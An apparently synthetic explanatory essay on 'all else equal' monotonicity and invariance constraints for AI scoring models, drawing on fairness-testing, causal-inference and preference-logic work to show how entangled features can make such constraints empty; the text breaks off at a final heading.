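# "All else equal" constraints on AI systems whose input features depend on one another

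## What does an "all else equal" constraint on an AI system say?

An all-else-equal (or ceteris paribus) constraint is a rule about how an AI system's output may respond when one input feature changes and every other input stays the same. Examples are "A higher income must never lower a loan score" and "The applicant's race must make no difference to the score". Such rules come up wherever software scores people, for instance in lending, hiring, university admissions, sentencing and medical triage. They are easy to state, and anyone who can run the model can try them out by changing one entry and running it again. The difficulty is that input features often depend on one another. A person's income is tied to her debts, savings and address, and outside a computer it seldom changes while all of these stay the same.

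We can state such a rule exactly by treating the model as a function f that takes a list of numbers or categories, called features, and returns an output such as a credit score. Let z be the feature the rule is about and x all the others. The output is then f(x, z).

### Monotonicity and invariance

A monotonicity constraint says that raising z may never lower the output (or, for a feature such as debt, may never raise it). Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, proposed building ethical rules into models this way, and their formal version is:

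f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every d > 0.

If f is smooth, this means that its slope in the direction of z is never negative. One of their examples is an app that advises parents on what to pay a babysitter, which should never recommend less money for more hours, all else equal. The inequality is weak enough that a model that ignores income altogether satisfies it, because its output does not change with income. Only a strict version, with > in place of ≥, would require the output to rise with income.

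The usual check follows the formula closely. *Talking Trees* (2025), a paper on decision trees, describes it as going through the test data row by row, moving the constrained feature from its minimum to its maximum while keeping the rest of the row fixed, and looking for any step where the model's output moves in the wrong direction. A model scores +1 if no row has a violation and −1 if every row has at least one.

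An invariance constraint says that changing z may not change the output:

f(x, z) = f(x, z′) for every x and every two values z and z′.

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, call software causally fair with respect to a characteristic if no two inputs that differ only in that characteristic produce different outputs. In their example, a bank's loan program reads an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested amount. The program is fair with respect to race if no two applicants who match on the other six entries get different answers. The procedure has hardly changed since. In an example from Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, a model predicts from age, relationship, work class and occupation whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. The tester changes the age from 23 to 33 and leaves the other three entries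 unchanged. If the prediction changes, the tester counts it as a fairness bug. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) states the same condition for race as a difference that must equal zero, and includes a test that simulates a change of race for each person in the data.

For a feature whose values have an order, invariance is monotonicity in both directions at once, so raising z may neither raise nor lower the output. "All else equal" causes the same problems for both forms of constraint.

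### What "for every x" covers

"For every x" covers every input the model accepts, whether or not it describes a person who could exist. One dataset that Du and Chen use has 19 features and allows 4.13 × 10¹⁵ inputs, which is tens of thousands for every person who has ever lived. Nearly all of these inputs describe no real person, past or present, though that alone does not make them impossible.

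Methods for training constrained models apply "all else equal" literally. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) draws batches of 1,024 points uniformly from the whole input domain, penalises violations of monotonicity there, and increases the penalty until the network passes a separate verification. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) criticises an older approach that penalised violations only between pairs of sampled inputs, because it generally doesn't guarantee monotonicity beyond those pairs.

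There are decent reasons to apply the constraint to all inputs, including unrealistic ones. Wang and Gupta see an advantage in the constraint's effect not depending on the data distribution, because the guarantee still holds if the mix of applicants changes. Galhotra and colleagues warn that a test restricted to realistic inputs can miss discrimination that a full test would reveal.

Still, it matters which inputs can occur. A possible input is a combination of feature values that can occur in the world, not just one that somebody can type in. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, distinguish unlikely inputs from physically or logically impossible ones. For example, the youngest defendant in a dataset is extremely unlikely to have the longest arrest record, but nobody can graduate from high school before being born or live in both Idaho and Los Angeles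 County. The boundary is blurred in practice because, as they point out, there is no reliable way to say exactly where a distribution ends.

How a model treats impossible inputs is largely an accident of how it was fitted. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of a retired child. The training data contains nothing like it, so the model has to extrapolate, and conclusions drawn from its output are unreliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such predictions undefined "in a deeper sense". Both works are about explaining models, and their objection applies differently to constraints. An explanation that relies on retired children is a bad one, but a rule that covers them is no weaker for it, because it still covers everyone else. Impossible inputs are a bigger problem for a score that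 averages over inputs. Galhotra and colleagues measure discrimination by the fraction of inputs on which the output changes, and a large share of impossible inputs can raise or lower that fraction without affecting any real applicant.

*SeFaR* (2026), a method for testing neural networks, requires that an altered input be realistic and differ from the original only in the target feature. Sometimes no input meets both requirements.

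### Three ways for features to be entangled

Features are entangled when they cannot vary independently. This can happen because one feature causes another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a farming team choosing a site for a rice paddy. A site 100 metres higher is about 1 °C colder on average, so the team cannot change the altitude while keeping the temperature the same.

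Two features can also depend on each other because they share a cause. Hip size and waist size rise and fall together because gaining weight increases both, although neither affects the other. When Mase and colleagues shuffled one of the two measurements across a set of real people, many of the resulting pairs were unlikely to occur in any person.

A feature can also be defined in terms of others. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) mentions population, GDP and GDP per capita, any two of which determine the third. The same is true of income, debt and the debt-to-income ratio on a loan form.

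Some features depend on one another more strictly than others. A heated greenhouse could keep a high-altitude field warm, at a price, and surgery could narrow a waist without changing the hips. But raising a country's GDP while holding its population and GDP per capita fixed is a contradiction, because GDP is the product of the two.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes entanglement geometrically. If a small number d of hidden variables generates n features with only slight noise, the inputs that can occur lie on or near a d-dimensional surface inside the n-dimensional space of everything one can enter, like a sheet of paper hanging in a room. Changing one feature alone generally moves the input off that surface. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports an example from a project on poverty estimation, where changing only a household member's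 schooling could produce ten-year-olds with graduate degrees. The remedy was to redraw the closely related features after each change, which makes the inputs more believable but gives up "all else equal".

### Interventions, direct effects and total effects

Describing what else changes when a feature changes requires a causal model. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) contrasts the common view of a classifier's features, as inputs that one can set independently, with a causal view that treats them as variables in a structural causal model. Such a model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved background term, which stands for everything the model leaves out.

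The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The position of the knob determines the gas level (if the gas is connected), the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the equations for all the others in force, so it can change that variable's effects but not its causes. Somebody could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, which would set the flame regardless of the knob's position. If the intervention sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare and the knob stays where it was.

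Intervening on a feature also changes the features it causes, but not those that only share a cause with it, even though the latter are correlated with it in the data. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the bank balance and approves the loan if the sum reaches $225,000. If her balance stayed fixed, she would need a salary of $100,000. But people in this example save 30 percent of their salary, so a raise to $85,000 also brings her balance to $28,000, which is enough for approval.

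The two calculations correspond to the total and direct effects that Pearl (2013) defines in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. The total effect of a feature is the change in output when that feature changes and the features it causes change with it. The direct effect is the change in output when the feature changes but the features it causes keep their old values. Pearl finds the idea of a direct effect in a 1996 US court ruling, where the question is whether an employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the ...". The two effects can differ in sign. In one of Pearl's examples, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. Whether the pill raises or lowers the overall risk depends on which influence is larger.

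A direct effect can also depend on the levels at which the other variables are held. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug has no direct effect on this patient if aspirin is held at its old level of zero, but it does have one if aspirin is held at any level where the drug works.

An all-else-equal constraint restricts the direct effects of a model's inputs on its output. Loftus and colleagues prove that a common kind of plot, which varies one input and leaves the others at their observed values, shows exactly that input's direct effects on the output. A monotonicity constraint requires that these effects never be negative. Because it holds for every input x, it also covers levels of the other features that the person being assessed would never reach. Other standards, such as counterfactual fairness,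 let a change in one attribute also change the features that depend on it.

### A loan model with two features

Consider a lender whose model reads an applicant's income z and debt x, both in units of 10,000 dollars. Income influences debt through a single equation:

x = z + u.

People borrow one extra dollar for each extra dollar of income. The background term u is a person's own leaning towards borrowing, which varies between people but not with income. An applicant with an income of 5 and a leaning of 1 has a debt of 6. If a pay rise lifts her income to 6, her leaning stays at 1 and her debt rises to 7. Her score is f(debt, income). The direct effect of the pay rise on her score is f(6, 6) − f(6, 5), and the total effect is f(7, 6) − f(6, 5).

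Suppose the lender now adopts the rule that a higher income must never lower the score, all else equal. One worry is that the rule constrains the score only on impossible inputs. It applies to pairs of applicants with the same debt but different incomes, and no such pair could exist if everyone had the same leaning u. Another is that it misses the changes people actually go through. The pay rise takes this applicant from a debt of 6 and an income of 5 to a debt of 7 and an income of 6. The rule doesn't cover that change, because the debt changes too.

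## What do these constraints achieve when built into a model?

A rule like the lender's can be worth having despite both worries, because models trained without one often behave indefensibly. Wang and Gupta justify building in such rules with two ethical principles. One is that a model should not penalise good attributes, so a student should never lose points for better grades. The other is that it should favour the less fortunate, so a poor school should never rank below a richer one that is otherwise the same. They express both as monotonicity constraints, with all other features held fixed, and take the list of features as given. They call the approach deontological because it limits how a model may treat an individual, whatever the results for groups.

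Cole and Williamson (2019) arrived at much the same rule at about the same time in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*. They argue that the applicants with grounds for resentment include anyone who would have done better with a worse test score.

Wang and Gupta trained several models to predict whether a law student would pass the bar exam from two inputs, the student's undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Even with 19,064 training examples, an ordinary neural network rated a student with an LSAT score of 15 and a 2.7 average as more likely to pass than one with the same score and a 3.5. Some combinations of grades and test scores were rare in the data, and the network may have fitted noise in those cases. Wang and Gupta point out that accurate data could have the same effect, for instance if one large university gave every student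 a 2.7.

The constraints removed these reversals without visibly reducing accuracy. Test accuracy was 94.89% for both the neural network and a simpler model without constraints, and 94.97% for the simpler model with them. But this is weak evidence that the constraints don't reduce accuracy, because 94.86% of the students in the dataset passed, so a program that predicted a pass for everyone would have been about as accurate.

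### How training enforces a constraint

Wang and Gupta's constrained model is a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Each curve joins 20 points with straight segments, and training adjusts their heights. The curve is monotone exactly when no point is lower than the one before it. An ordinary training step may break this rule, so after each step the procedure moves the heights to the nearest set that satisfies it. For example, heights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 would become 0.2, 0.45 and 0.45. Because the model adds the curves, the effect of raising one feature doesn't depend on the others, and 19 comparisons between neighbouring points are enough to guarantee the constraint for every x.

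Neural networks mix their inputs, so they need a different method. Cole and Williamson force every weight between a constrained feature and the output to be positive, so that raising the feature can only raise the output. An old drawback is that non-negative weights combined with ReLU, the most popular activation function, allow only curves whose slope never decreases, so such a network could not learn that the tenth year of work experience adds less than the first. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if they alternate between ReLU and its mirror image. Their design matched or beat eight earlier methods on five datasets, though often by a small margin. On loan defaults, the accuracy of all nine methods lay between 63.7% and 65.4%.

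Penalizing violations during training doesn't restrict the network's architecture, but Sartor and colleagues object that developers usually apply the penalties only at points from the dataset, so the model may violate the constraint elsewhere. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) lists another alternative, which alternates training with a solver that looks for violations and repairs them.

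When features depend on one another, the choice of method also affects which inputs the constraint covers. A penalty applied at real people's data mostly covers combinations of feature values that can occur, whereas a constraint built into the network's structure also holds for combinations that cannot.

### What the constraints cost

Wang and Gupta's second experiment used records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan. The unconstrained model rated people who were five or six months behind on their bills as safer than people who were two or three months behind. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind, so the averages for that group were very noisy. When Wang and Gupta used all 24 features and constrained the six that record repayment, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. They attributed the drop to chance, since training accuracy had barely changed.

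Later work on the same data makes it seem more likely that the constraints make predictions slightly worse. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained models in three standard libraries for gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Koklev measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. On the Taiwanese data, the constraints lowered AUC by 0.8 to 1.2 percent, more than chance would explain in all three libraries. This result isn't exactly comparable with the earlier one, because Koklev also constrained credit amount, education and marital status.

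Across five credit datasets, the loss ranged from about zero to 2.9 percent. It was smallest on the two largest datasets and largest on a set of about 10,500 Polish company records, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 features. (Two of the 41 are liabilities divided by assets and its inverse, so neither can change while the other stays fixed.) When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints, so that their directions were wrong, the average loss rose from 0.9 to 8.6 percent, and the loss on one consumer dataset rose from 0.2 to 21.2 percent.

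Lenders seem willing to give up some accuracy to satisfy these constraints. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) describes monotone boosting as the de facto standard in credit modelling, and treats a model that violates the constraint as inadmissible however accurate it is. Tan applies the constraint to whole payment histories, so raising the balance in any past month can never lower the predicted risk.

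This stricter rule can also prevent a model from rewarding borrowers for paying down debt. Suppose one borrower owed $10,000 a year ago and has steadily paid it down to $2,000, while another has owed $2,000 all along. The first had a higher balance in every earlier month, so the model can never rate her as safer than the second, even if paying down debt is an excellent sign of low risk. Tan notes that the rule excludes many standard credit attributes for this reason, including changes in balance and months since the last missed payment.

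### Comparing two features

An ordinary monotonicity constraint compares inputs that differ in one feature. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, study pairwise monotonicity, which says that one feature must matter at least as much as another. In their credit example, three inputs count an applicant's late payments: those 30–59 days late, those 60–89 days late and those at least 90 days late. An extra payment in a later band should raise the predicted risk at least as much as an extra one in an earlier band. If a counts the more serious item, b the less serious one and x stands for everything else, the constraint on the predicted risk f is:

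f(a, b + c, x) ≤ f(a + c, b, x) for every c > 0.

The strong version requires this for all values of a and b, and the weak version only where a and b are equal.

The difference matters because unpaid bills get older. When a payment goes from 50 to 80 days late, the count in one band falls by one and the count in the next rises by one. Ordinary monotonicity doesn't cover this case, because two inputs change at once. Chen and Ye trained a model that satisfied both ordinary and weak pairwise monotonicity. An applicant with one late payment in each band had a risk value of 3.9 on the model's internal scale. If she left the most recent bill unpaid until it moved into the middle band, her risk value fell to 3.4, so she could improve her credit score by paying later. In a model with the strong constraint, the same delay raised the value from 3.1 to 3.2.

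The strong constraint does not fit well with additive models. Chen and Ye show this with data on reoffending, where the constraint says that a felony must count for at least as much as a misdemeanour, a less serious crime. In their additive model a third felony added nothing to the predicted risk, so under the strong constraint no misdemeanour could add anything either. With only the weak constraint, the model gave two felonies a lower value (0.37) than one felony plus one misdemeanour (0.50). Chen and Ye then let the model treat the two counts jointly, which changed the values to 0.54 and 0.53. The classification error rose only slightly, from 33.5% to 34.3%. They enforced the constraints by penalising violations on a grid of points, increasing the penalties until no violations remained on the grid, but had no certificate that the constraints held between those points.

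Pairwise monotonicity is still an all-else-equal constraint, with everything except the two counts held fixed. It handles ageing bills because Chen and Ye knew that a bill that leaves one band enters the next. A lender would need similar knowledge to write a rule for income and debt, where it is much less obvious how much one changes with the other.

### Gaps between groups

Wang and Gupta also hoped that constraints on the treatment of individuals would narrow gaps between groups. They tested this on 619,327 school projects that teachers had posted on the website DonorsChoose for donors to fund. The model predicted which projects would count as "exciting", a label that depends partly on whether a project is fully funded. Two constraints favoured poorer schools and projects that reached more students.

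Wang and Gupta divided the schools into four poverty levels and measured the largest amount by which a poorer level's rate of positive predictions fell below a richer level's. The constraints cut this shortfall from 0.00704 to 0.00017 with two features, but only from 0.00751 to 0.00261 with 28. All of these gaps are below one percentage point, and the two-feature model ranked projects barely better than guessing (its AUC was about 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5). The experiment is therefore modest evidence of a benefit, but one of Wang and Gupta's theorems helps explain why the benefit would shrink as features are added.

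Their Lemma 1 concerns a model whose scores are never negative and which never gives a member of group k a lower score than a member of group j with the same other features x. For each value of x, divide its frequency in group j by its frequency in group k, and let C be the largest of these ratios (for continuous features, the largest ratio of densities). Then:

average score of j ≤ C × average score of k.

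The proof starts by replacing everyone in group j with a member of group k who has the same x. Under the constraint, this cannot lower the average score. The new average uses group k's scores, weighted by how common each x is in group j. No x has more than C times the weight it has in group k, so the new average is at most C times group k's own average.

Suppose x is a single yes-or-no feature, such as having taken advanced courses, which equals 1 for 80% of group j and 10% of group k. The model scores an applicant 0.9 if x is 1 and 0.1 otherwise. It ignores group membership, so it satisfies the constraint. The averages are:

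group j: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

group k: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Here C is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so by the lemma, 0.74 is at most 8 × 0.18 = 1.44. This bound is uninformative because no applicant can score above 0.9. The model treats members of both groups identically at every x, but one group's average score is still about four times the other's.

Wang and Gupta acknowledge that a monotone model can leave such gaps. They prove that replacing a model with the nearest monotone one cannot worsen the shortfall between the lowest and highest levels of the protected feature. The replacement can still worsen the shortfall between levels in the middle, which grows from 0.85 to 1.2 in their example.

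Requiring equal averages across groups does not replace a monotonicity constraint, and the two work better together than either does alone. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that accepts all men above a certain height and all women below it. If men and women had the same distribution of heights and the cutoff were the median, the team would accept half of each sex, but at any given height it would accept everyone of one sex and no one of the other. Cole and Williamson found a less contrived case in a simulation. Adding a penalty for unequal acceptance rates cut the majority's advantage from an odds ratio of 2.58 to 1.13 (1 would mean equal odds), but the model then rated everyone with a qualification score between 0.9 and 4.0 below people who scored exactly 0.9. Adding a monotonicity constraint as well removed these reversals, and the odds ratio was 1.11.

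### Does it help that the guarantee ignores the data?

The guarantee still holds when the mix of applicants changes, which Wang and Gupta rightly count as an advantage. But the averages depend on who applies. If advanced courses became as common in group k as in group j, the gap in the example would vanish without any change to the model. Accuracy can also change. Tan trained models on mortgages from a boom and tested them on mortgages from a crisis, with default rates that differed sevenfold. The guarantee still held, but the learned monotone features now improved predictions only with some random training seeds, unless Tan also let two economic indicators adjust how the model weighted past balances.

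Wang and Gupta also admit that the method is fully effective only if developers identify and constrain all relevant features. This removes much of the advantage of a guarantee that doesn't depend on the data, because developers need the data to choose what to constrain. In the example, the whole disadvantage of group k comes through x, and developers can discover that only by looking at how x is distributed in the two groups.

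Adding inputs either weakens the lemma's bound or leaves it unchanged, because the ratio for a coarse description of people is an average of the ratios for finer descriptions. With ten features like x that are independent of one another within each group, C would be 8¹⁰, which is more than a billion.

If the groups do not overlap, there is no bound. Let x be 1 for everyone in group j and 0 for everyone in group k. The ratio at x = 1 is then 1 divided by 0, so no finite C exists. The model still satisfies the constraint, with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, and another model could satisfy it with averages of 1 and 0. The constraint only protects a member of group k from doing worse than a member of group j with the same x, and here no member of group j has the same x as a member of group k.

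## What does the constraint require when no possible input differs in one feature alone?

If no two possible inputs differ only in a given feature, an all-else-equal constraint on that feature doesn't limit how a model treats real people. Such pairs can be missing among all applicants, not just between two groups with no x in common. A lender can cause this by accident by adding a column to the loan form.

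### Adding the debt-to-income ratio

Suppose the lender's model reads three numbers: debt x, debt-to-income ratio r and income z, with debt and income in units of 10,000 dollars. An applicant with a debt of 6 and an income of 5 has a ratio of 1.2. Since r is defined as x / z, anyone who knows the debt and the ratio can work out the income:

z = x / r.

Two applicants with the same debt and the same ratio therefore have the same income, so no two applicants differ in income alone. (The exception is people with no debt, whose ratio is zero whatever they earn. The rest of the example leaves them out.)

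The lender's rule is still that a higher income must never lower the score, all else equal. Now take this model:

f(x, r, z) = 100 − 5x / r.

The model satisfies the rule because it ignores the income column, so changing that column never lowers the score. But x / r, the debt divided by the debt-to-income ratio, is the applicant's income, so the model deducts five points for every 10,000 dollars she earns. The applicant with a debt of 6 and an income of 5 scores 75. Someone with the same debt and an income of 6 has a ratio of 1 and scores 70.

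A strict rule, under which a higher income must raise the score, fares no better. The lender can add a term to the model:

f(x, r, z) = 100 − 5x / r + (z − x / r).

The term in brackets is zero for every real applicant, so the two scores are still 75 and 70. But if an auditor changes the first applicant's income from 5 to 6 and leaves the other two columns alone, the applicant's score rises from 75 to 76. The audit suggests that the model rewards income, although it penalises income for every real applicant with a debt.

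Without the ratio column, the rule would have compared the two applicants, who have the same debt but different incomes, and forbidden these scores. The ratio adds no information, because it can be computed from the other two columns, yet adding it makes the same scores comply with the rule.

Rounding makes little difference. If the form gives the ratio to two decimal places, people with a debt of $60,000 and a ratio of 1.20 can earn between about $49,800 and $50,200. The rule then covers some real pairs, but only those with incomes within about $400 of each other, and the first model still satisfies it.

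### The general result

The argument works for any features tied together in this way. Let x again stand for all features other than z, and suppose that each x occurs in the world with at most one value of z. Geometrically, each line along which only z varies meets the set of possible inputs at most once. Call that one value z(x), and let g be any way at all of scoring the possible inputs. Then define a model on every input by

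f(x, z) = g(x, z(x)),

with some constant, such as 0, for any x that never occurs. This model gives each possible input the same score as g does, and it doesn't depend on z. It therefore satisfies a monotonicity constraint on z in either direction, and an invariance constraint as well. Since g could be anything, the constraint excludes no treatment of real applicants.

Features can also be tied together by facts about the applicants rather than by definition. In the earlier model with two features, debt would determine income if everyone had the same leaning towards borrowing. A lending model that penalised debt would then penalise income too, and no comparison between real applicants could show which one the lender had meant to penalise.

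The result concerns a constraint on one feature, and two constraints that are empty separately may not be empty together. Suppose the lender also requires that a higher ratio never raise the score, all else equal. On its own this rule is empty too, because debt and income determine the ratio. But with inputs in the order debt, ratio, income, the two rules together imply

f(6, 1, 6) ≥ f(6, 1.2, 6) ≥ f(6, 1.2, 5).

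The first step changes the ratio and the second changes the income. The middle input is impossible, but the two outer ones are real applicants with the same debt, and the richer one must now score at least as high. This requirement excludes both models above. In general, a set of monotonicity constraints restricts the scores of two possible applicants only if one of them is at least as good on every constrained feature and equal on all the others. So whether a lender's rule on income restricts any scores can depend on which other rules are imposed with it.

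### "All else equal" preferences

Logicians ran into the same difficulty with preferences. Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1963 book helped found the logic of preference, wanted to define what it means to prefer one thing to another, all else equal. Seligman and Girard (2011), in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning*, credit him with the example of someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella. That person may well prefer an umbrella and boots to a raincoat and no boots, but this comparison doesn't count, because only one option includes boots.

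The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives von Wright's principle of amplification, under which someone prefers p to q exactly if she prefers p to q both when r is true and when r is false, for any r that the preference doesn't mention. Von Wright later described such a preference, in *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972), as one that holds between any two possible worlds that differ only in p and q.

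In *Everything Else Being Equal*, van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008) made "all else equal" precise by grouping situations that agree on everything to be held equal, and comparing situations only within a group. They distinguish this from "all else normal", which allows exceptions in unusual circumstances, as when someone prefers red wine to white unless fish is served. An all-else-equal constraint on a model doesn't allow such exceptions, since it applies at every setting of the other features, however unusual.

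One of von Wright's principles is that nobody strictly prefers both p to q and q to p. Van Benthem and colleagues note that the principle can fail if p or q never occurs, and they call this caveat harmless. But by their definition, the principle also fails when both occur but never within the same class. Suppose a man always wears boots with his umbrella and never with his raincoat. If boots are among the things held equal, no two situations can be compared, so he counts as preferring each to the other. The same problem arises in the loan example, so the caveat is not harmless for a lender's rule.

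"All else equal" works well when the other things can stay the same. Van Benthem and colleagues apply their logic to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game would gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Players choose their strategies separately, so one can always switch alone.

Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one, meaning any square one that did not differ significantly in height, wood, price and so on. Requiring only near equality is sensible for tables, but for loans it turns an empty rule into one that is far too strong. Suppose a richer applicant must never score lower than a poorer one whose debt and ratio are each within 0.1 of hers. The first applicant earns $50,000 and owes $10,000. Each of the next 200 applicants earns $5 more and owes $500 more than the one before.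 Each step satisfies the tolerance, so the score can never fall. The last applicant earns $51,000 and owes $110,000, and the lender must rate her at least as highly as the first.

### Nixon's button and the tailless kangaroo

Statements about what would have happened are the plainest case of having to decide what to hold equal. In the philosopher David Lewis's account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if, among the possible worlds where A holds, B holds in those most similar to ours. In 1975 Kit Fine objected with an example. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear missile. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses it and a tiny miracle stops the launch seems much more similar to ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's account seems to make the statement false.

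Lewis replied by ranking the kinds of similarity that matter. Girard and Triplett (2016), in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*, instead proposed stating explicitly what is held equal. Their conditional consists of a supposition, a consequence, and a set of facts to hold fixed. To evaluate it, they discard every world that differs from ours in any of those facts. They then find the remaining worlds most similar to ours where the supposition holds, and check whether the consequence holds in all of them.

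In our world, no miracle stopped a launch. Holding that fact equal excludes the worlds where a miracle stops the launch. The nearest remaining world where Nixon presses the button has a holocaust, so the statement that there would have been a holocaust is then true, and the opposite statement is false.

Choosing that one fact takes judgement. Von Wright's rule would make the choice mechanical by holding equal everything the statement doesn't mention. In this example, that adds a second fact, that no missile was launched. But every world where Nixon presses the button contains either a launch or a miracle, so none of them keeps both facts equal. The statement that all the remaining worlds contain a holocaust is then true only because there are no such worlds, and the statement that all of them contain no holocaust is true for the same reason. Girard and Triplett conclude that the facts held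 equal must be independent of the supposition, a condition that entangled features violate.

*Cartesian Counterfactuals* (1980) quotes a passage in which Lewis discusses the sentence "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". We cannot keep everything but the tails as it is. If the tracks in the sand stay the same, something other than a tail must have made them. If the kangaroos' genes stay the same, genes must work differently from the way they do. Keeping one thing exactly equal forces a larger difference somewhere else. The paper instead evaluates the sentence relative to a small, informal theory of the relevant aspects of the world. Similarly, the columns of a loan form determine what an all-else-equal constraint keeps the same. Adding a column can therefore leave no two possible applications that differ in one feature alone, in which case the constraint requires nothing.

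### Keeping as much equal as possible

If we cannot keep everything equal, we could try to keep as much as possible equal. Girard and Triplett consider two ways of doing this. The first ranks worlds by how many of the listed facts they share with ours and breaks ties by overall similarity. The second ranks one world above another if it keeps all the listed facts the other keeps and at least one more, and uses overall similarity when both keep exactly the same facts. If each of two worlds keeps a fact that the other loses, the second method ranks neither above the other, and the consequence must hold in both.

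The results for Nixon's button are:

| Facts held equal | Reading | "There would have been a holocaust" | "There would have been no holocaust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No miracle | All three | True | False |
| No miracle, no launch | Keep everything equal | True | True |
| No miracle, no launch | Keep the largest number equal | False | True |
| No miracle, no launch | Keep a maximal set equal | False | False |

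With two facts on the list, the launch worlds keep one (no miracle) and the miracle worlds keep the other (no launch). Counting gives a tie, which overall similarity breaks in favour of the miracle worlds. The other method doesn't trade one fact against another, so it keeps both kinds of world, and neither statement holds in all of them. Girard and Triplett don't think every row describes the story fairly. They think the launch has to be free to vary and only the absence of a miracle should be on the list.

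The result of counting also depends on how we describe the facts. Delkos and Girlando (2023), in *A significance-based account of ceteris paribus counterfactuals*, replace the miracle with two small technical errors. The launch worlds now keep two facts (neither error occurs) and the error worlds keep one (no launch), so counting makes the holocaust statement true. Delkos and Girlando propose to weigh facts by significance instead. A launch then matters more than both errors together, so the holocaust statement is false when all three facts are on the list. But they calculate the weights from an ordering of worlds by similarity, which somebody must supply first. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* argues that there is no good way to combine similarities in different respects into one overall measure, which would count against any method that relies on such an ordering.

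A lender would face the same choices. The applicant with $60,000 of debt and an income of $50,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 1.2. To decide what her score should be if her income were $60,000, the lender could keep her debt the same, which lowers her ratio to 1, or keep her ratio the same, which raises her debt to $72,000. Each option leaves one other column unchanged, so counting unchanged columns gives a tie. But if the form also lists her monthly repayments, and these are a fixed share of her debt, keeping her debt the same leaves two columns unchanged and breaks the tie. The other method applies the constraint to both options, so the lender would have to promise that she won't score lower with the higher income, even if she also has $12,000 more debt.

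The pay rise described earlier brings her debt to 7 and her ratio to about 1.17, changing both columns. Both methods rank this outcome last.

### Does the constraint still affect what a model learns?

A defender of the constraint can point out that the emptiness result allows the model to be any function, whereas real models come from a limited class. A linear model, for instance, adds up fixed multiples of debt, ratio and income, so it cannot divide debt by ratio to recover income. If the lender forbids a negative multiple of income, the model can only approximate a penalty on income using debt and ratio.

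This protection depends on a mismatch between the model and the tie. Suppose the form lists salary, other income and total income. A linear model can then penalise total income exactly, through its two parts, and ignore the total. An additive model like Wang and Gupta's, with a separate curve for each feature, can do the same with the debt-to-income ratio, because

log z = log x − log r.

The score −log x + log r is the sum of one curve for debt and one for the ratio. It equals −log z, so it falls as income rises and ranks real applicants in the same order as the first model above. More flexible models can represent more kinds of ties between features.

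Another reply is that training data are limited, so a constraint can improve a model by ruling out functions that would predict badly. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* cites supporting evidence from simulations with four freely varying features and 400 training samples, in which enforcing monotonicity reduced both systematic error and the variation between fitted models. But when features depend on one another, many functions agree on all possible inputs, and the constraint may only change which of them training produces.

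The constraint can still make some difference to real applicants. Many training methods penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. Suppose a model is a weighted sum of log debt, log ratio and log income, and the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. The score −log z, which falls as income rises, has the smallest penalty, 2/3, when the weights are −1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. If the weight on income may not be negative, the smallest penalty is 2, with weights of −1, 1 and 0. The constraint triples the penalty for lowering the score as income rises, so training will tend to lower it less. This effect weakens as the data grow and disappears if the method doesn't penalise large weights, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that made a monotonicity constraint attractive.

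The problem also remains when the constraint is applied only at real people's data. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) penalizes the model wherever it has a negative slope at a training point. Each training point is a real applicant, but the slope measures how the model's output would change if her income rose slightly while her debt and ratio stayed exactly the same, which is impossible.

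### Errors, forgeries and future applicants

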